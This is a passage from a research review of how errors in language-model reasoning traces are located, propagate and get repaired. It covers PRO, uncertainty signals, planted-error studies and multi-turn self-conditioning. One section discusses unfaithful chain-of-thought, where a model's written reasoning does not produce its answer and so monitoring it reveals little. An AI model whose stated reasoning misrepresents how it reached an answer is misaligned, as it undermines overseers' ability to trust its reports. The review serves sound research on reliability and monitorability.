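A forward-only checker would reject step 3. The two checks disagree at step 2, so PRO splits steps 2 and 3 into smaller pieces and checks them again. If the checks still disagree, PRO treats step 2 as the point of exposure. A language model then reads the whole trace and proposes up to five origins of the error. PRO rewrites each candidate step, repeats the checks on the new version, and has the model choose the most likely origin based on all this evidence.

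In the rewriting test, the step where the error began could fail the outgoing check after it is repaired. For example, if PRO corrects step 2 to 168, the new step no longer supports a step 3 that divides 158. Wang and colleagues treat the test as one piece of evidence, not as proof, which seems wise.

The PRO paper's own example concerns a 10-year-old boy who has recently developed diabetes and needs daily insulin. The question is what damaged his pancreatic islet cells, which include the cells that produce insulin. Step 2 of the trace makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 make reasonable statements about genetic susceptibility and immune cells. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", but beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug that increases urination. Graph of Verification (GoV), a forward-only method, located the error at step 5, while PRO located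 it at step 2, which matches the label. The example shows that PRO can find an earlier flaw, but not that this flaw caused the later one, since the furosemide mistake does not obviously follow from the claim in step 2.

The gains over GoV vary a lot. The first two rows below give the F1 score for finding the first error, averaged over the same four checking models. The other rows give scores for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on sums of numbers arranged in triangles.

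| Test | Errors | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems from ProcessBench | natural | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| Medical reasoning | planted | 37.1 | 47.0 |
| Number triangle, size 2 | planted | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Number triangle, size 4 | planted | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Number triangle, size 6 | planted | 72.3 | 79.8 |
| Number triangle, size 8 | planted | 46.6 | 56.5 |

PRO has little advantage on the only natural errors in the table. This may be because grade-school solutions are short, so few steps separate where an error begins from where it shows. The triangles support this explanation, since PRO's lead grows with their size. But these tests don't cover natural errors in long traces, the case that matters most.

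PRO also rejected more correct medical traces than GoV did with all four models. Some increase in false alarms is to be expected, because Wang and colleagues prove that adding an outgoing check can make the first alarm earlier but never later. An earlier alarm is useful only if it is right. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B, removing the final choice among candidates reduced PRO's F1 from 79.1 to 57.8. So the two checks mainly help to list candidates, and most of the accuracy comes from a model that sees the whole trace and compares them.

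### Uncertainty as a locator

An easier way to find an error would be to use the model's own uncertainty. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested several uncertainty signals on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They kept only the first wrong step from each flawed trace and measured how well each signal separated these steps from correct ones. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

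| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence that the step is right | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Average likelihood of the step's tokens | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Token entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GIBS (agreement with correct solutions) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The first signal is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its step is correct. This was no better than chance in any of the three models. Token likelihood did even worse in the DeepSeek model, where the first wrong steps tended to have more probable tokens than right steps did.

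Entropy carries some information about where an error is, but too little to locate it in a long trace. If an AUROC of 0.68 held within a trace of 99 right steps and one wrong one, about 32 right steps would look more suspicious than the wrong one. At 0.79, about 21 would. Zhu and colleagues found an average spike in entropy at failure onsets, which is compatible with this because entropy can also spike at many points where nothing goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that high entropy may only mean that the model has several good ways to continue, so they combined it with the variance of entropy over a window of 15 tokens. Root errors were most frequent where both were high.

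Entropy appears to be an even weaker signal of error in mathematics. When Liu and colleagues scored all the steps of solutions to competition problems, not only the first errors, entropy had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.52 in all three models. This conflicts with the clear difference Zhu and colleagues report for similar problems. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues had the models write their reasoning as a structured list of sub-questions and results, which may remove the hesitant passages where entropy is high. Uncertainty may also reflect the trace as a whole more than the position of its first error. In *AbductionBench*, expressions of uncertainty and backtracking were more common in incorrect traces around the midpoint, well after contradictions had appeared.

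A more basic limit is that a model can misread a question and then carry out the wrong task with complete confidence. Misreadings and wrong plans were the two most common types of failure in the traces described at the start of the report.

Liu and colleagues' method, GIBS, avoids this by comparing a trace with other solutions. They sample 20 solutions to each question and find the sub-questions and intermediate results that a solution shares with those that reached the right answer. A small network learns to predict, from a single solution, which steps belong to this shared structure, and it assigns low confidence to the rest. The network needs known answers only for training.

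GPT-4o produced the labels behind these scores, so the researchers also examined 50 wrong traces from each of two models by hand. The step with the lowest GIBS confidence matched the step that people identified as wrong in 80% of the DeepSeek traces and 60% of the Phi-4-reasoning traces. An unusual but valid step can also get low confidence, and between 15% and 22% of the steps in the lowest-confidence fifth were correct.

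Pointing to low-confidence steps also helped models correct themselves. After a model answered a MoreHopQA question wrongly, the researchers told it so and asked it to try again. Showing it the confidence of each step as well raised the rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5%. In one question, the model had to find the palindrome closest to the year the publisher of the *Bellingham Review* was founded. The publisher is Western Washington University, founded in 1886, but the model used 1977, the year the magazine began. It did not find the mistake when told only that its answer was wrong, but it rechecked the publisher and answered correctly when the early steps were also marked as doubtful.

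## Planted errors: which mistakes a model repairs and which reach the answer

In a natural trace, a wrong step and a wrong answer can have a common cause. The problem may be so hard for the model that it would have failed even if that step had been correct. Studies that only observe traces, including the work on natural failure onsets, have trouble ruling this out.

Planting an error in a correct trace leaves the problem, the model and the earlier steps unchanged, so if the altered step leads to more wrong answers than the original step does, the alteration caused them. Suppose a model continues the bakery trace twenty times from each version of a step. It reaches the correct answer, 21, nineteen times from 14 × 12 = 168 but only twelve times from 14 × 12 = 158. The planted error then accounts for about seven failures in twenty. The continuations from the original step are needed because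 a model that solved a problem once may fail on the next attempt.

The drawback of planted errors is that they differ from the errors a model makes on its own. An experimenter needs a correct trace to alter, so planted errors fall on problems the model can solve, whereas natural errors cluster on problems that are hard for it. A planted error is also one the model was unlikely to make. A model that writes 158 itself must have given that number a reasonable probability at that point, while a model that would have written 168 may detect the conflict as soon as it processes 158. Both differences should make planted errors easier to repair than natural ones.

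### Reasoning models usually recover

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each model's own correct traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the length, made one of seven changes and sampled eight continuations. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, and produced about 2.9 million traces.

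In one problem, the model must find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) The researchers inserted into one trace the invented fact that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the condition in the problem.

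The table lists the seven changes and how much each one lengthened or shortened the traces of two of the models, not counting the inserted text.

| Change to the trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step from another model | +1% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −62% | −44% |
| Random characters scattered through a step | +6% | +6% |
| Wikipedia paragraph in place of a step | +54% | +167% |
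| Wrong next step | +10% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +15% | +18% |
| Start of reasoning about an unrelated topic | +22% | +35% |

The models recovered nearly every time under most of these conditions. When the researchers planted a wrong step 30% of the way through the reasoning on the logic problems, eight models still answered between 94% and 100% correctly, and only the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse, at 63%. The researchers then planted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B still scored 99%, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 94% to 85%. If each wrong step had the same independent chance of ruining the answer, the 7B model would have fallen to about 74%, so the damage seems concentrated in a minority of problems or traces.

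Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. When QwQ-32B took over a disturbed trace from the 1.5B model, it succeeded on 97% of problems. When the 1.5B model took over from QwQ-32B, it succeeded on 67%, only slightly above its 65% on its own traces.

Early changes did more damage than late ones, likely because the model has little correct work to reuse 10% of the way through a trace. By 90%, the trace often contains a full solution and a check of it.

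These results don't establish that reasoning models repair nearly all their mistakes. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the results cover recovery well within the models' ability. Some of the planted errors were also not errors. Another language model wrote the wrong steps, and in the published example for the two-digit problem, its step says that putting a 5 in front gives 500 plus the original number, which is 12 less than nine times the original. This correctly restates the problem. If many of the wrong steps were like this, the recovery rate for them is too high. The false facts, which the models also handled well, are less open to this doubt.

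### Doubt, paraphrase and cost

After a change to the trace, the models often wrote sentences that expressed doubt, such as "Wait, actually, is that correct?" These made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces. Their share jumped after a change, most sharply after noise or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share of doubting sentences was slightly higher in traces that ended in the right answer.

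Von Recum and colleagues regard doubt as a central recovery mechanism, but their own test gives mixed support. On the logic problems, they forced the models to write "Wait" straight after a change. This helped by 7 to 21 points, depending on the position, when the inserted text had started on an unrelated topic. After a wrong step or a false fact, it helped by about one point at most. The models were already close to perfect in those cases and had little room to improve, but the result doesn't show that expressing doubt is what repairs a wrong step.

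Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it planted no error. Afterwards only about 8% of sentences expressed doubt, half the normal rate, and most models stopped much sooner. The researchers' explanation is that rewriting removes the hedges and self-corrections, and the model then continues in the more assertive style and checks less. This is plausible, but the paraphrase replaced the whole trace so far, while the other changes affected a single step. A language model used to compare the versions also classified 7% of the mathematics paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones as not equivalent to the originals, so lost content may explain part of the drop. Two of the models wrote more than three times as much after a paraphrase, instead of stopping sooner.

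Recovering from a wrong step lengthened the trace by between 9% and 32% in eight of the nine models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's trace grew by 390%, but it grew by 404% after a correct step from another model, so the error was not the reason. Irrelevant text lengthened traces much more, and a Wikipedia paragraph made the 1.5B model's traces more than seven times as long.

### A wrong number in the last step

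Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found nearly the opposite. They took correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without special training for long reasoning, altered steps in them, and had the model continue. Numerical errors changed a value slightly, and symbolic errors swapped an operation for its inverse, such as plus for minus.

| Steps in solution | Altered step | Type of error | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
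|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | numerical | 95.8% | 81.1% | 14.6 |
| 4 | 3 | numerical | 95.8% | 66.2% | 29.6 |
| 4 | 4 | numerical | 95.8% | 44.1% | 51.7 |
| 2 | 2 | symbolic | 98.9% | 54.9% | 44.0 |
| 3 | 2 | symbolic | 96.2% | 78.3% | 17.9 |
| 3 | 3 | symbolic | 96.2% | 39.4% | 56.8 |

The researchers call this late-stage fragility and suggest that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it approaches the answer. However, an appendix to the same paper gives drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean that an error's position hardly matters. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so the exact sizes of the drops are doubtful.

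Taken at face value, the table suggests that an error's effect depends mainly on whether it is in the last step. A symbolic error at step 2 lowered accuracy by 44 points in a two-step solution but by only 18 in a three-step solution. The last step of a GSM8K solution normally states the answer. If the bakery trace ends with "168 ÷ 8 = 23, so each bag holds 23 rolls", the planted error is the answer, and the model can only recover by contradicting a solution that looks finished. Perhaps more surprisingly, Qwen2.5-7B still got 44% of such cases right.

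This removes much of the conflict with the results from reasoning models. A long reasoning trace cut at 90% contains a lot of correct work before the error, and the model can write as much as it likes afterwards, while a four-step solution offers neither. The models' training also matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* ran the same test on three models and found that planted errors reached the answer less often in a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning than in two ordinary ones. Errors also propagated less often from late positions than from early ones, but the latest position was three quarters of the way through, so the study didn't test the final step. Room for repair also depends on the task's format, because a wrong result stays in the history of a multi-turn task.

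Zhang and colleagues used their findings to build ASCoT, a method that checks late steps more strictly and rewrites suspicious ones. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B only from 86.2% to 86.9%. Accuracy was 85.0% when the model could see the flawed step while correcting it and 86.1% when it wrote a new step without seeing the old one, which supports the view that faulty text is better removed.

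### Can models find their own errors?

A model usually has to find a mistake in its text before it can repair it, and early language models were poor at finding mistakes. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset for testing whether models can find the first wrong step in traces from five tasks. Models generally struggled to find the mistake, but they could improve the answer when told where it was. The researchers concluded that finding mistakes was an important bottleneck for self-correction.

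Von Recum and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. The table shows the share of cases in which each model located the error.

| Task | GPT-4 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nested brackets | 17.1% | 35.8% | 66.7% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 25.0% | 66.9% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0% | 78.3% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 86.8% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
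| Sorting words | 35.0% | 29.2% | 53.2% | 64.3% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did far better than GPT-4 on every task, even though only GPT-4 had worked examples in its prompt. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore out of date, at least for tasks whose steps are this simple to check. But another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, did worse than GPT-4 at logical deduction and word sorting.

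The test also differs from self-correction because it tells a model to look for a mistake in a finished trace. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, and concludes that they fail to correct themselves mainly because they don't notice errors as they write. Inserting uncertainty expressed as percentages steered them away from wrong paths. But even when given the error's location, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so finding the error is only part of the difficulty for models of this size.

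The way a model writes its reasoning can make an error easier to find. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters write one complete thought at a time. If the final answer was wrong, the model read the numbered thoughts, identified the first faulty one and started again from the thought before it. The researchers compared this method, Thought-ICS, with one in which the model wrote an ordinary trace and quoted the faulty passage.

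The text that the model kept counted as clean if it contained no error. With separate thoughts, 60% to 80% of restarts had clean text, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary traces, where the models tended to pick a passage after the real mistake. Restarts from clean text were two to four times as likely to produce a right answer as restarts from text with an error. This is good evidence that leftover errors hinder recovery, although harder problems could also cause both bad localization and failed restarts.

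The labels for first errors are uncertain because the three commercial models that assigned them named the same thought in only 51% of cases. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest thought named. A tested model could also get error-free text by choosing an early thought, but the larger models' choices clustered around the labeled position, so they did not mainly rely on this.

When an outside check identified the models' wrong answers, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20% to 40%. Part of that gain comes from the check itself, which ends the process as soon as an answer is right, so repeated guessing can raise accuracy. Ordinary traces gained less with the same check.

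Without the outside check, the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer needed correction. With a single self-check per round, the process made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Checking nine times and continuing only if all nine checks found the answer wrong lowered these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%. The method fixed more than it broke when it returned to the original answer whenever the model ran out of rounds, or rejected its answer but could find no faulty thought.

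### Wrong reasoning, right answer

Some recoveries leave no sign in the reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a reasoning trace, ending with an arithmetic error, and let four reasoning models continue it. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left and Janet earned $20, and ended its reasoning. Its final answer then correctly gave 3 + 4 as 7, with 9 eggs left and earnings of $18.

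On GSM8K problems, the three R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error in the reasoning itself in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it in the reasoning more often, in 43% of cases, and only in the answer in 20%.

The same study gives the clearest sign that planted errors differ from natural ones. On unaltered GSM8K problems, R1-32B reached a wrong conclusion in 5.5% of its traces, and its final answer was right in only about one in eleven of those. After a planted error, it gave a right answer from wrong reasoning in 74% of all cases. A lower rate for natural errors is expected, since they come from the few grade-school problems that the model gets wrong, but the gap means that recovery from planted errors can't be used to estimate how often a model recovers from its own mistakes.

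Phan and colleagues think the models detect the planted error internally. Alternatively, the models might disregard their reasoning and solve the problem again when they write the answer. To test this, the researchers removed the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, and R1-32B still recovered in 67% of cases. It recovered in 63% when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". It recovered in 72% on new problems with changed names and numbers, which makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorized the answers.

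The test without the question shows that the model reads the trace, but not that it notices the error. In the egg example, the trace still contains the 3, the 4 and the 16. A model that copies the solution and recalculates each sum will write 3 + 4 = 7 whether or not it noticed the 6. A stricter test would remove the question and change one of the inputs, such as having Janet bake with five eggs instead of four. Redoing the sums would then not give the right answer, and nothing in the remaining text would reveal the mistake.

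Better evidence that the models detect errors comes from their hidden states. The researchers computed a "critique vector" by averaging the hidden states for final answers that recovered from a planted error and subtracting the average for ordinary answers to the same problems. The vector made words such as "Wait" in R1-32B and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B more likely. Adding it while Qwen3-4B worked on problems with planted errors raised accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made all four models about 5 points better at locating the natural errors in ProcessBench, so the vector has some connection with finding mistakes beyond planted ones. Its effect on ordinary problems was small, with R1-32B improving from 94.3% to 95.0% on 500 MATH problems.

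Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had less success. They could predict from hidden states whether a trace was correct, with an AUROC of 0.95, but none of their four attempts to use this signal to fix errors worked. One attempt also added a direction to the hidden states. The contrast fits the idea that a model can often repair an error on a problem it can solve, but that a signal that something is wrong doesn't enable it to solve a problem it otherwise couldn't.

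### Repaired or never used?

An answer can also stay the same after an error is planted because the written step never affected it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several of the standard tests for whether written reasoning affects the answer in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer at once, or replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. If the answer rarely changes, the model was probably not relying on the reasoning.

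Cutting the trace short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without reasoning, so it didn't need the trace there, while reasoning raised its AQuA score from 28% to 43%. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could do more without it.

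Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference in 2023. The traces averaged four sentences, so they presumably contained few of the doubts and checks that paraphrasing removes from newer models' long traces.

A model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it keeps its answer, but these tests treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) therefore changed numbers in valid traces and separated recoveries that the written reasoning explained from those it did not.

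*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* made a similar distinction on a larger scale. The table gives its results for Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on problems the model had first solved correctly.

| Problems | Right answer, no mention of the error | Right answer, error corrected in the text | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
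| Exam questions (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is fairly reliable, but the division between the other two is not. A language model sorted the continuations, and when the researchers reworded its instructions, the share of right answers without a correction ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who sorted 500 of the continuations agreed with each other 97% of the time but with the original labels only 76% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the language model had labeled a correction where both people found none.

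The first column also mixes different behaviors. A model that silently redoes a sum can write the same text as one that never took the planted number into account. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* calls both bypass, which describes the text accurately but doesn't show what the model did.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoided the problem of sorting text by measuring confidence. They corrupted one step, deleted the later ones and had the model answer immediately, which gave it no chance to write a correction. The measure uses the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one:

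Loss of confidence = 100 × (margin with clean trace − margin with corrupted trace) / size of the clean margin

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A loss near zero means the corrupted step had little effect, and a negative value means the model became more confident in the right answer.

On GSM8K, the average loss was about 96% for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma answered 99% of artificial logic puzzles correctly, yet its loss on them was −52%. Its written reasoning evidently did not produce those answers, so monitoring it would reveal little about them.

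Ye and colleagues also report that a corrupted step matters most when it comes 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, and that later steps have little or even negative influence. But for two of the three models, the last step was the most influential in the logic puzzles. Deleting the later steps also makes the effect of position hard to interpret. As the researchers point out, a corrupted late step may matter little because the earlier steps already determine the answer. The study used 100 examples per task and included no reasoning models, so it is better evidence that models differ in how much they rely on the trace than that this reliance fades at a particular point.

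A planted error can be more informative if it implies a particular wrong answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) plants such errors and counts how often the answer changes to the implied value. In the bakery problem, an experimenter could plant 14 × 12 = 176, which leads to 22 rolls per bag. An answer of 22 would show that the model used the planted total, while 19 would show only that the change disrupted the model.

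If the answer stays at 21, the experimenter still has to determine whether the model corrected the planted error or ignored it. Testing the model without any reasoning would help, because a model that can't find 21 unaided must be using the trace. The experimenter could also plant a correct step from the same source at the same point. A model that ignores the step should react the same way to both versions, while a model that detects the error should express doubt, recheck or write more after the wrong one.

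The experiment by von Recum and colleagues allows a rough comparison of this kind. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote 10% more after a wrong step but only 1% more after a correct one, and across the nine models doubt rose least after harmless changes. So at least some of those recoveries were real responses to the error. The same comparison has not yet been run on the R1 models that changed $20 to $18 without comment.

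## Errors across many turns: a running sum and agent tasks

After a planted error in a single trace, a model can go back to the problem and work it out again. This is harder over many turns, because each result becomes the starting point for the next and old mistakes stay in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task in which errors can't come from missing knowledge or poor planning. The model first receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives it one word, and it must look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total.

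Here are three turns, with numbers from the paper's sample prompt. The last column is an invented run with a mistake at turn 2.

| Turn | Word | Its number | Correct total | Run with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

Turn accuracy is the share of turns with a correct update. In the invented run, the model correctly adds −64 to 67 at turn 3, so that turn counts as right even though the total is 10 too high. Task accuracy is stricter because it is the share of runs with no mistake so far.

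### Accuracy falls as the turns pass

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason in writing. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at turn 1. But even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half the runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, the compounding formula gives about 69 turns before that happens. Larger models lasted longer, but turn accuracy also declined over the course of the runs. Propagation can't explain this decline, because turn accuracy doesn't count an inherited wrong total as an error.

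Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they had to do only one part of the task, either looking up numbers or adding two given numbers. Accuracy slowly declined when they had to add a given number to a running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up.

Accuracy might have declined because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, so length does some harm. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning and attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely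 way, since a list of wrong totals is likely to be followed by another wrong total.

The scoring could exaggerate the effect. A model that restored the correct total after an error would be marked wrong for that turn, because its answer would not equal the previous, incorrect total plus the new number. This probably matters little, because in another test even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six of these numbers without writing out their reasoning.

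Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. They still became less accurate as the history contained more errors, so scale had largely fixed the decline due to length but not the decline due to self-conditioning.

### Why thinking models were immune

Qwen3 models that think before they answer showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task rather than to produce a likely continuation. The setup also deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so the model may have treated each turn independently. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

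These models may therefore have avoided their faulty history rather than resisted it. Non-thinking models improved similarly when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns. Earlier turns are easy to drop in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs. But a programming agent may need a record of what it tried fifty steps ago, so deleting its mistakes could also delete useful information.

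Gemma 3 models, which lacked that training, still did worse after a history with errors, even when they reasoned step by step. Telling them to recheck the total at each turn helped at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. The same instruction barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

### What happens to the constant error rate

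The formula p^t assumes a constant error rate, but in the running-sum task the rate can change for two reasons. Length can raise the hazard, which is the chance of a first mistake at a given step when all earlier steps were correct. Self-conditioning makes further mistakes more frequent after the first, but it can't raise the hazard because there are no earlier errors to condition on.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a wrong update at each turn until its first mistake, and a 5% chance at each turn afterwards. About 37% of 100-turn runs will be flawless, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the average run will contain about 2.5 wrong updates instead of one. Self-conditioning therefore matters little to someone who discards every run with a mistake, but a lot to someone who hopes a run will recover. It also makes the number of errors late in a run a misleading measure of how hard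 the late steps are.

Sinha and colleagues also gave thinking models all the words in a single turn and searched for the largest number of additions the models could complete with at least 80% accuracy. The results are from 2025, and several newer generations of models have appeared since. The last column converts each length into a constant error rate, which is only a rough guide for the reasons above.

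| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

### A counter that only breaks when disturbed

Two studies from October 2026 take this further. One examines which part of a step fails, and the other examines how much an early error can grow. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter that goes up by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stayed in its history.

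Scoring the parts separately gave different results from the running sum. In 20 runs, the counter was right on all 8,000 lines. Errors in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although the data are consistent with a moderate rise. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, with its hazard rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

Even that rise comes partly from harder questions, because a repeat from 300 records earlier can't occur before step 300. Repeats 5 or 40 records apart occurred throughout, and the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second, an increase that the distance between repeats can't explain.

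The counter also went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, while copying and adding showed no clear change. In another test, Serval altered one line of the history so that the counter was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong value in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true value came before every record, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

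A single reminder was much less reliable. Under the repeated irrelevant text, 15 runs went wrong and received one reminder each. Five never returned to the true count, and four returned but later went wrong again. This suggests restating important values often instead of relying on a model to track them. But the reminders came from a program that knew the true count, and a real system would also need a source of correct values.

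The perfect counting result is consistent with the running-sum result, because adding one to the previous line is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total. Serval tested one fairly small model, so the result is also weak evidence about thinking models.

### How far can one error grow?

Self-conditioning concerns new mistakes. Whether an existing error changes in size depends on the calculation. In the running sum, a total that is 10 too high stays 10 too high as long as the later updates are right. In other calculations, the error may shrink or grow.

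Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, derive a limit on this growth. They use the Jacobian, a table of how much each part of a later step changes when each part of an earlier step changes slightly. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small error. An error at step t can reach the last step directly or through any of the steps between, so there are many routes. Multiplying the norms along each route and adding up the products gives the amplification factor ρ(t). The bound is then

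extra loss ≤ C × [ρ(1)ε(1) + ρ(2)ε(2) + … + ρ(T−1)ε(T−1)] + a second-order term

Here T is the number of steps, ε(t) is the largest error the model makes at step t when all earlier steps are right, and C is a constant that depends on how the loss is measured. The extra loss is the difference in loss at the last step between working from the model's own earlier steps and working from correct ones.

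If each step depends only on the one before it, an error can spread by only one route. Over ten steps, norms of 0.9 shrink the error to about a third of its original size, while norms of 1.5 make it 58 times as large. In a language model, steps can also draw directly on everything earlier, so an error can spread by many routes and can grow even when all the norms are below one. If all the norms are 0.5, the routes over ten steps add up to a factor of about 19.

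Li and colleagues tested the bound on three small models they had trained to run graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, in one to six steps. The bound and the actual loss rose together. The bound was about 8 times the actual gap for the Qwen model, but 100,000 to a million times the gap for the Llama and Gemma models. It is a worst-case limit, so a large value doesn't mean that errors will grow that much. The bound was more useful for guiding training. Methods that lowered the norms raised accuracy by 3.5% on average over seven tasks and by 8.2% on longer inputs.

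### When steps become actions

Agents take actions, such as running a program, opening a web page or sending a message. Calling a calculator is about the simplest such action. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve problems through a fixed set of actions, including planning, calling a calculator and checking the result. They report where the first error occurred for Falcon-H1R-7B on grade-school problems before training, after training to imitate example action sequences, and after further reinforcement learning.

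| First error | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| While reading or planning | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| At the calculator step | 4.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| After a correct calculator result | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Average position (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Imitation reduced planning errors but added calculator errors, because the model had begun to use the calculator. It made no calculator calls before training, so the 4.9% listed under calculator errors for that stage presumably refers to arithmetic in ordinary text. The first error came later on average, which Dixit and colleagues take as a sign of more durable reasoning.

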